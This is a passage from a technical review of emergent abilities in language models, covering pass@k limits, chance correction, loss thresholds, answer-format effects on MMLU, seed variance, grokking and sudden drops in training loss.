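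Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, found a more basic limit, which is that n attempts per question determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many questions the test has. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of a million questions and succeeds on half. It might have a 50% chance on every question, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Adding another million questions wouldn't distinguish these cases, but a second attempt at each question would, because the share solved at least once would rise to 75% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second. Estimates of pass@k for k above n usually depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies across questions.

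To see how much this matters, they took published records of 10,000 attempts per problem, for four combinations of model and benchmark covering maths and programming, and calculated what 16 attempts would have revealed. Even with an unlimited number of similar problems, the share left unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, Kazdan and colleagues' method underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. In the raw records, almost all of those failures came from one problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

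This result doesn't undermine the enlarged arithmetic tests or the average pass rates from PassUntil, because one attempt per question is enough to estimate average single-attempt accuracy with enough questions. But forecasts that use a separate curve for each question, like the most accurate ones for HumanEval, need many attempts at every question.

### Guessing and unreliable checks

PassUntil works only when random guessing almost never succeeds. On four-option questions, a model that knows nothing passes 25% of the time, and this hides small improvements. Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and rescale the rest, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

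adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance turns an accuracy of 26% on four-option questions into 1.3%, but it doesn't remove the noise from guessing. With 7,500 questions, an accuracy of 26% would be only two standard errors above chance, about the usual threshold for calling a difference real. On a task where guessing never works, a model with a success rate of 0.04% would get at least one of 7,500 questions right about 95% of the time. The rule that a test can detect a success rate as small as one divided by the number of questions is therefore far too optimistic for multiple choice.

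Krajewski and colleagues dealt with the noise by fitting their curves only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance. This is reasonable for forecasting, but it excludes the flat stretch of near-chance scores that the dispute is about, so their smooth curves can't show whether models were improving gradually before their scores rose above chance.

Guessing can also affect written answers. In Emoji Movie, an answer passes if the film's title appears anywhere in it, so a model can pass by accident when the title is a common word such as "it". Hu and colleagues removed nine such questions after finding that pass rates on them hardly depended on model size. They also removed three date questions whose answers the model could copy from the prompt. Even one question in 50 with a 10% chance of an accidental pass would add 0.2 percentage points to the average, nearly as much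 as the 2.4-billion-parameter model's whole score on Emoji Movie.

The method also needs an automatic check that is almost never wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge open-ended answers. But if the judge wrongly passed one bad answer in 1,000, and the model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, there would be about 100 false passes for each correct answer. Sampling also takes a lot of compute when answers are long. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 100,000 attempts at a single question would use a billion tokens. For hard reasoning tasks, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid sampling and instead measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution.

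## Models trained from scratch and compared at equal loss

Models within the families in this dispute are hard to compare because they often differ in more than size. LaMDA's two largest models, for example, trained on far more text than the smaller ones. To avoid this problem, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained 31 models from scratch on a single corpus. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they compared these models by pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than by size or compute.

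### Equal loss, equal scores

The researchers trained all 31 models on the same mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved and tested a copy of these three about every 43 billion tokens, so each run has dozens of data points. The other 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

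The 12 tests came in pairs, one English and one Chinese.

| Type of task | Tests | Scored by | Scores as loss falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | Exact match | Rise from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag, ClozeT | Multiple-choice accuracy | Rise from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE, C3 | Multiple-choice accuracy | Rise from the start |
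| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande, CLUEWSC | Multiple-choice accuracy | Rise from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU, C-Eval | Multiple-choice accuracy | Stay at chance until loss reaches about 2.2 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K and a Chinese translation | Exact match | Stay at chance until loss reaches about 2.2 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the points from models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. Plotting the same scores against training compute gave different curves for different model sizes on most tasks.

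At least on this corpus, models with the same average loss were mostly good at the same things. This wasn't guaranteed, since two models could have the same average loss but different strengths.

### The threshold near 2.2

On the two exam benchmarks and the two sets of maths problems, all three large models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also found tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent.

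A small test set can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. The benchmark has 14,042 questions, so luck typically moves a guessing model's score by only about 0.4 percentage points.

The threshold is based on only three training runs. The 28 smaller models were each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and they all stayed close to chance on these four tests. The agreement among three models of such different sizes is good evidence that size alone doesn't decide when scores start to rise, but weaker evidence that the four tests share exactly the same threshold.

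Du and colleagues propose a new definition to replace the one that Wei and colleagues had based on model size. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. In symbols:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f increases as loss falls. Performance is on a scale where random guessing counts as 0. To recover the older definition, they combine this with a scaling law for loss, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀ and α are constants. The ability then appears in models with at least

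N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. The required size is very sensitive to the threshold. If L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.3, for example, moving the threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 roughly doubles the model size needed. "About 2.2" is therefore a rough guide for anyone planning a larger model.

The new definition doesn't require a sharp change. Since f can rise as slowly as you like, a curve that bends gently upwards at η qualifies.

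Comparing models at equal loss still supports the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but in a weaker form. Flat scores don't show where the loss threshold is. But once one model has crossed it, a scaling law for loss can estimate when other models trained on the same corpus will. The first model can be fairly small, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold after enough training.

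### Confidence and the Brier score

Du and colleagues tested the 2023 explanation by re-scoring the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both improved markedly once loss fell below the same threshold. But the Brier score had also been improving before that point, while accuracy was still at chance.

As with LaMDA, the earlier improvement could simply reflect less overconfidence. The table shows how large this effect can be for a model that ignores the question, picks one of four options at random, gives it a fixed probability and divides the rest evenly among the other three.

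| Probability given to the random pick | Average Brier score | Questions right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 70% | 1.02 | 25% |
| 40% | 0.78 | 25% |
| 25% (all options equal) | 0.75 | 25%, with ties broken at random |

In the first row, the model scores 0 on the quarter of questions it gets right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. By the last row the score has halved to 0.75, although the model is guessing in every row. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the baseline for guessing, and their models didn't beat it until they reached the loss threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the same problem in the 2023 LaMDA result. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than an even guess.

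However, a model can score worse than 0.75 and still do better than guessing. For example, a model that gets 40% of questions right but always gives its choice a probability of 90% would score about 1.05. The probability the model gives the correct option is the better test here. The correct answers in both benchmarks are spread evenly over the four letters, so a model that ignores the question gives the correct option an average probability of 25%, however confident it is. The threshold also appeared on this measure.

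On these two benchmarks, converting probabilities into right and wrong answers doesn't cause the flat stretch. This is a counterexample to the idea that emergent abilities disappear under continuous metrics. But the researchers scored the maths problems only by exact match, so those two curves could still have the cause that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

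In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options labelled A to D, and the model has to predict a letter. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with iron as option B. A model may have learned that the answer is iron without having learned to reply "B".

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the ability to connect answer letters to their options "symbol binding". It suggests that training on computer code helps, because code often uses one symbol to stand for something else. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct letter doesn't solve the problem, because if a model lacks this ability, the letter probabilities don't measure what it knows.

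The cloze format is an alternative in which the model sees only the question and researchers compare the probabilities of the four answer texts. Gu and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-7B-0424, in both formats as it trained. In the cloze format, its MMLU scores were informative early in training. In the lettered format, they stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose and overtook the cloze scores.

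Fifteen finished models showed a similar pattern. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest scored near chance in the lettered format but above it in the cloze format. The strongest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 93.7% in the lettered format and 69.0% in the cloze format, so the cloze format isn't simply easier.

The format can greatly affect how Pythia models score on MMLU. Du and colleagues could not use these models to check their threshold because even the largest does no better than chance on MMLU. But Gu and colleagues, using the cloze format, measured 37.7% for a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters.

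More recent training runs show the same pattern. *IronLLM* (2026) compares two runs from scratch on MMLU and C-Eval, the two exam benchmarks with the 2.2 threshold. The cloze curves are smooth, while the lettered scores fluctuate around 25% early in training. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a longer delay in SmolLM2, a small model that began to beat chance on lettered MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens, long after its cloze score had levelled off.

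Even a model trained to follow instructions can have trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports that early versions of a 3-billion-parameter model wrote out the correct answer in a paragraph when the prompt asked for a single letter. The developers added practice questions that stated which label belonged to which option, so the model only had to copy the label.

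*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested the effect of practice more systematically. It gave 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the same extra training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from benchmarks other than MMLU. The questions totaled 30 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. Many older models that had scored at chance on MMLU gained more than ten percentage points.

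Before the extra training, models from after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU by about 7 points at equal compute. Afterwards the difference was half a point and not statistically significant. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the cloze format, but they led by about as much as on MMLU when the same questions came with lettered options.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that emergence fades gradually as models get more training on the type of task in the test. With enough of this training, abilities become visible in much smaller models. They point out that the training makes emergence fade on MMLU, where changing the metric does not.

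A large part of the flat stretch in scores on multiple-choice exams answered by letter probably reflects the answer format. This differs from the 2023 explanation because re-scoring the same outputs would not remove the format's effect. Researchers would have to ask the question differently or train the model further. The model does change when it learns to use the letters, but describing that change as a sudden gain in knowledge of law or history would be misleading.

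Having to answer with letters may not explain the whole threshold. Du and colleagues note that RACE has a similar prompt format to MMLU, yet scores on it improved from the start. They think MMLU's threshold comes from its difficulty, since RACE supplies the text that contains the answer. If the models also answered RACE with letters, they must have learned to use them, at least in that setting, before they could do MMLU. GSM8K has no lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced emergence there too, but they used about 600,000 maths examples, which presumably taught the models some maths.

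Above-chance cloze scores are also imperfect evidence of knowledge, because a model might pick the right option just because it is the most natural-sounding phrase, without using the question. Looking inside the network is more direct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) separates three stages of answering a lettered question: judging each option, selecting the best one and connecting it to its letter. Applying the same analysis to copies of a model from before and after the threshold would show which stage had changed.

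### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer another explanation for flat scores. They suggest that as small models scale up, they get worse on some questions and better on others, and these changes cancel out.

They tested 56 openly available models on six multiple-choice tasks: MMLU and five from BIG-Bench, including arithmetic and questions in Persian. Their metric for a question is

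score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, the worst possible answer scores −1, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it doesn't depend on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

For each task, Wu and Lo identified the amount of compute at which the accuracy curve began to rise sharply, which was about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations on MMLU. They defined a question's difficulty as the average score on that question across all models trained with less compute than that, then sorted the questions by difficulty into ten groups.

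On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved, giving a U-shaped curve. On the easiest ones, it improved, got worse and then improved again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, at about the same scale as the jump in overall accuracy. Averaged over all questions, the continuous metric still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, though it was smooth on the Persian questions.

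For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to solve a simpler task, which leads them to wrong answers. One MMLU question asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 18% to the correct ending, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to the reverse, which would be correct without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

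The difficulty measure leaves room for a simpler explanation, because the same small models determined which questions counted as easy and supplied the early part of each curve. Suppose medium-sized models strongly favor one option, while smaller and larger ones stay close to 25% on every option. The medium-sized models' guesses would then influence the ranking most, and questions would count as easy where those guesses happened to be right and hard where they were wrong. The medium-sized models would look unusually good on the easy group and unusually bad on the hard group, even if no model had learned anything.

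The dozen MMLU questions that Wu and Lo print as examples look rather like this. The probabilities listed come from three Pythia models, all small enough to help set the difficulty ranking.

| Average probability of the correct option | 70 million parameters | 160 million | 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six easy questions | 28% | 57% | 30% |
| Six hard questions | 26% | under 10% | 18% |

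The middle model is far from 25% in both rows, and the largest is closer to it. Twelve hand-picked questions can't establish the cause, but the results fit a change in confidence at least as well as a change in knowledge.

Luck alone can't explain these trends, though. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead of their continuous metric, small models got almost none of the hardest questions right on MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian task. If 30 models had guessed independently on four-option questions, their average accuracy on the hardest tenth would still have been about 11%. The models must have made the same mistakes, whether because of misleading questions or a shared preference for certain options. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would test the trends better.

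In the paper's other checks, the pattern did not hold for every metric or task. The U-shape on hard questions largely disappeared when performance was measured by accuracy. Performance on arithmetic and the Persian questions no longer got worse at any scale when it was measured by the correct option's raw probability instead of its share of the probability given to the listed options. The pattern was also absent from three tasks without emergence, including ARC and HellaSwag.

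### Forecasting the rise from the two groups

Wu and Lo used the opposing trends to forecast accuracy above the threshold, in a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted one curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, using only models below the threshold. They averaged the two curves to forecast the overall continuous score, then converted this into accuracy with a straight-line relationship also fitted to those models.

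The method predicted a sharp rise on MMLU and captured the acceleration on arithmetic, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy did neither. This suggests that scores on individual questions can reveal a coming improvement before it is visible in overall accuracy.

The test was easier than a real forecast because Wu and Lo chose the form of each curve after seeing the pattern. They used a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a quadratic for hard ones. A quadratic fitted to a U-shaped trend always predicts that performance will eventually rise. Higher-degree polynomials forecast badly, and so did the fifth-degree curve on MMLU when the researchers left out the models closest to the threshold and stopped at about 63% of the original compute limit. Berti and colleagues add that the method relies on thresholds and difficulty levels identified afterward, which may limit its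 use on new tasks.

### Other corpora

A loss of 2.2 has no fixed meaning outside the corpus and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. Loss is lower when the text is more predictable or the tokenizer cuts words into smaller pieces. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared set of public texts, with a correction for vocabulary size.

In two other model families, Pythia and Meta's LLaMA, models of different sizes but equal loss also performed about equally on six tasks per family, except for the largest LLaMA model early in training. Neither family could be used to test the threshold, because Pythia never rose above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's progress on those tests during training.

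Equal loss does not reliably predict equal performance when the training data differ. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque and other languages. One version trained on only the new language, and another on a mixture with 20% English. The two versions reached almost the same loss on unseen text in the new language, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other made no similar gain at any point in training.

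The version without English quickly lost most of its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and the loss on Basque text didn't show this. Berti and colleagues say the result directly contradicts the loss-threshold account. That seems too strong, since Du and colleagues claimed equal performance only for models with the same data, tokenizer and architecture. But the result does mean that nobody can apply a threshold from one corpus to another.

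Another experiment that Berti and colleagues describe suggests why some thresholds exist and why they depend on the data. Xinran Gu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *OLMES*, trained models on web text mixed with a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Larger models had a lower critical share. They argue that a network has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces the loss most, so it learns the biographies only when it is large enough or they are common enough. The change appeared in the loss on the biographies, so the metric didn't create it.

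Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12. This result is still compatible with a loss threshold, because models of the same size reach different losses when their training data differ. They would therefore cross a threshold at different sizes, and the average score across thousands of models would rise gradually with size.

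Models with the same data, architecture, size and loss may still perform differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), training runs that differed only in their random seed had pretraining losses clustered around one value, but their MMLU results fell into separate groups, even under a continuous metric.

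## Repeated training runs and progress within a single run

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. If two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different abilities, some of the apparent effect of size is due to chance.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures this luck on two tasks small enough for researchers to train 200 or 250 models at every size. The tasks were adding two long numbers and counting upwards from one number to another. Models trained on sums of at most 35 digits were tested on 40-digit sums, and models trained on counting sequences of length 30 or less were tested on sequences of length 60.

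At many sizes, the results fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. The researchers then drew one curve per seed, with a single run at each size, as most studies do. By BIG-Bench's breakthroughness and linearity measures, some seeds gave a jump and others a steady rise. On the counting task, seed 93 jumped and seed 205 rose almost in a straight line, although both used the same data and settings. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so seed 93 is not special and each curve is in effect a series of independent draws.

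Suppose the high group scores 90%, the low group scores 5%, and the chance of being in the high group rises by 20 percentage points with each step up in model size.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of landing in the high group | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% or 90% | 90% | 90% |

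The average rises in a straight line, but someone who trained one model per size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, which could come at any of four places, and a 41% chance of seeing a curve that goes up and down.

In the real experiments, both the chance of success and the scores of successful runs changed with scale. On the addition task, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs, while the most common score jumped. Between two and three layers, however, successful runs appeared suddenly. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect at the length they had trained on. The researchers conclude that each task needs a minimum capacity, which can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. But 250 failures in 250 runs are compatible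 with a success rate of about 1%, so the onset may be less abrupt than it looks.

Scores can also fall as models grow because a training run becomes less likely to succeed. When the researchers widened the counting models at a fixed depth, average accuracy dropped and then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the drop came from a lower chance of success. Wei had cited tasks on which models get worse before they improve as evidence against the metric explanation. Some of those dips could be due to luck in whether a run succeeded, since the published curves usually come from one run per size.

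Exact match on such long answers might have created the two groups by itself. The researchers therefore took the highest loss on any token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test. The groups persisted under this continuous metric, though they were clear for addition and more blurred for counting. The metric is still severe, since only the worst token in each answer counts. The 2023 argument is about the average per-token loss, which would separate the groups less if the failing runs got only a few digits wrong.

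### Repeated runs on MMLU and on English grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained up to 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10% they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. A score near 0% is worse than guessing and means the copy didn't reply with a valid letter. So the two groups at 10% differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format.

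The split also showed in the loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). At 5%, groups were visible in the loss that were not visible in accuracy.

At 10%, every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached chance level or better. The researchers attribute this to size, but they also trained the larger copies for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two. They were also repairing a damaged model, and ordinary pretraining may be less erratic. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally appear at similar stages in repeated pretraining runs, although some runs differ substantially.

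A third task, turning statements into questions, shows that results can vary more between training runs for larger models than for smaller ones. A model should turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The training questions fitted both rules, but on the test the correct rule scores 100% and the simpler one 0%. Across 80 seeds, three-layer models clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models consistently applied the correct rule and scored 100%, but some consistently applied the simpler one and scored 0%.

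In these results, the change is sharp for an individual model but gradual across the population. Someone who knew how the odds of success changed with size could forecast the share of large models that would succeed, but not whether the one large model a company can afford to train would be among them. Training many small models could still provide a warning. If 10% of runs succeed at some size, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success, whereas a single run would probably fail.

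### Grokking

Other researchers have followed a single model through training and looked for signs of progress before its scores improved. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported that in networks trained on small artificial datasets, accuracy on unseen examples could rise from chance to perfect long after the network had fitted the training data. Smaller datasets required more training.

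Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. The network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but reached nearly 100% on the test pairs only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

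The finished network adds numbers by rotation. It represents a number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 marks, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. To score a possible answer c for the sum of a and b, it calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is largest when c is correct. The network computes this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. A wrong answer can come close to the maximum for one value of k, but not for all five.

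The researchers then used these five frequencies to re-examine the network at earlier points in training. To calculate the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, which showed how well the rotation method worked on its own. To calculate the *excluded loss*, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which showed how well the network performed from memorization alone.

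| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls as the network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises as the network relies less on memory |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The network developed most of its method during 8,000 epochs in which the test loss hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to the last stage, when weight decay (a training rule that shrinks the network's weights) removed the remaining memorised answers.

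This supports the idea that gradual change can underlie a sudden jump, but in a different way from the 2023 experiments. Test loss is already a continuous metric, and it dropped suddenly too. The researchers found the gradual change only by analyzing the network's internal computations.

Grokking also depends on how researchers train the network. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, the delay between fitting the training pairs and solving the test pairs disappeared, although both losses still fell sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the artificial datasets where it was first seen. Language models usually see far more data and repeat it far less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nobody has shown that the numerical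 findings apply to large-scale pretraining.

### Hidden progress in learning parities

A long plateau can occur without memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a stream of fresh examples, so there was nothing to memorise. The task was sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues also used, in which the network must discover which few bits of a string matter. This is hard because someone who knows only some of the relevant positions, say two of three, can still only guess.

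Most of the networks showed no improvement in error or loss for a long time, then solved the task quickly. Two results count against blind search, in which a network tries combinations until it hits the right one. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million training runs did. How long a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which training examples it happened to get.

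Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, for some networks, each training step pushes the weights on the relevant bits slightly harder than the others. An idealised network makes the effect easy to follow. Split the input into three groups of bits with one relevant bit in each, and let the network multiply three weighted sums, one per group. If every weight starts at 1, the three relevant weights grow together, each at a rate equal to the product of the other two:

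dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t)

The remaining weights stay at 1 on average over the data. With 10,000 bits in each group, the network's error changes as follows.

| Training time t | Relevant weight w | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 49.97% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

For nine tenths of the training time, the relevant weights grow without noticeably reducing the error, because the combined effect of thousands of irrelevant bits outweighs theirs. The researchers proved that, with three or more relevant bits, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

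For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random labels. The error of some wide networks fell from the start, without a plateau, so the plateau depends on the network as well as the task.

In his Windows on Theory post, Barak described the parity result as similar to the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues. In both cases, gradual change lay behind a jump in performance. Scoring the answers differently revealed that change in the GPT-3 experiment, but the answers in the parity experiment contained almost no sign of it.

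### Abrupt drops in the loss

The best-known abrupt change in a language model's training loss comes from induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The gap was under 0.15 early in training, grew to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there.

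Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall training loss had a visible bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". It also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, showed no such change. When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough, the one-layer models improved as well. The researchers had only about 15 snapshots for the largest models, so the timing there is less certain.

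A sudden drop like this can still come from parts that develop gradually. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) gave two-layer networks two labelled images and asked for the label of a third that matched one of them. The networks first learned to guess between the two labels, stayed at 50% accuracy for a while, then quickly reached almost 100%. By holding certain internal signals at fixed values throughout training, the researchers identified three parts that each developed smoothly. They suggest that the interaction between these parts causes the drop. If so, the drop is sudden for a reason similar to the one for exact match, where several things must go right at once. But here that requirement is inside the network, so changing the metric could not remove it.

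*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested the metric explanation directly on BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model got better at picking the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

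Both changes stayed abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence. They also stayed abrupt when the researchers measured training by how far the weights had moved, so a sudden burst of larger steps does not explain them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better architecture or better training settings might make the jumps disappear.

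Most changes during training are too small to show in the average loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study by Chang and colleagues (2024) that tracked the loss on a million individual tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at points that were consistent from run to run, a pattern that random noise would not produce.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

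Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden changes happen throughout training and that averaging conceals them. A single token may depend on several skills, so they split its loss further, according to the directions in which the network's weights moved. For each direction,

change in loss ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved

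They add a correction for curvature, sum the changes over training, and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

They tried the method on a three-layer model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the tokens that involve carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. With the new method, such tokens made up 97% of one group. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some of these groups, loss dropped suddenly along one direction while ordinary loss fell smoothly.

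The groups correspond to recognisable skills, which suggests that the method finds something real. It is less certain how abruptly the model learned those skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 35.5% of the groups in the addition experiment had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none when they used ordinary loss. But their formula finds the point where a curve bends most and checks whether that point comes after the average loss has flattened. Even a gently bending curve has such a point, so the 35.5% is the share of groups that changed late, whether sharply or gradually.

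Here a different measurement turns a smooth curve into jumps, the reverse of the 2023 experiments. The model's predictions on these tokens improved gradually because gains and losses along different directions partly offset one another. A sudden drop along one direction is therefore evidence about how the network learned, but a user wouldn't have noticed a sudden change.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from studies like these that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites Kangaslahti and colleagues, who followed individual models through training, and Wu and Lo, who compared finished models. Wu and Lo's result therefore doesn't show how quickly any one model changed during training.

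### Measures found afterwards

A gradual internal measure is weak evidence if researchers can choose it after seeing the jump. A network has so many internal quantities that some will rise steadily by chance, and even the number of training steps rises steadily before every jump. To support the claim that the ability itself developed gradually, a measure has to track something the ability depends on. Nanda and colleagues met this standard. Removing the five frequencies from the finished network's calculations ruined its performance, and removing everything else improved it.

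To forecast the drop in test loss, someone watching the network at epoch 5,000 would have needed to know what to measure and what level it had to reach before the drop began. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network. They also tracked how strongly the network concentrated on a few frequencies, which did not require knowing the frequencies in advance, but that measure rose sharply only once the test loss was already falling. They say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen.

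In the idealised parity network, two early measurements of w would be enough to calculate when the network will solve the task, even with the error still at 50%. Since w = 1/(1 − t), 1/w falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = 1. This works because the formula was known before training started. For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues' measure can be used without knowing which bits matter, but there is no equally simple formula for the finishing time.

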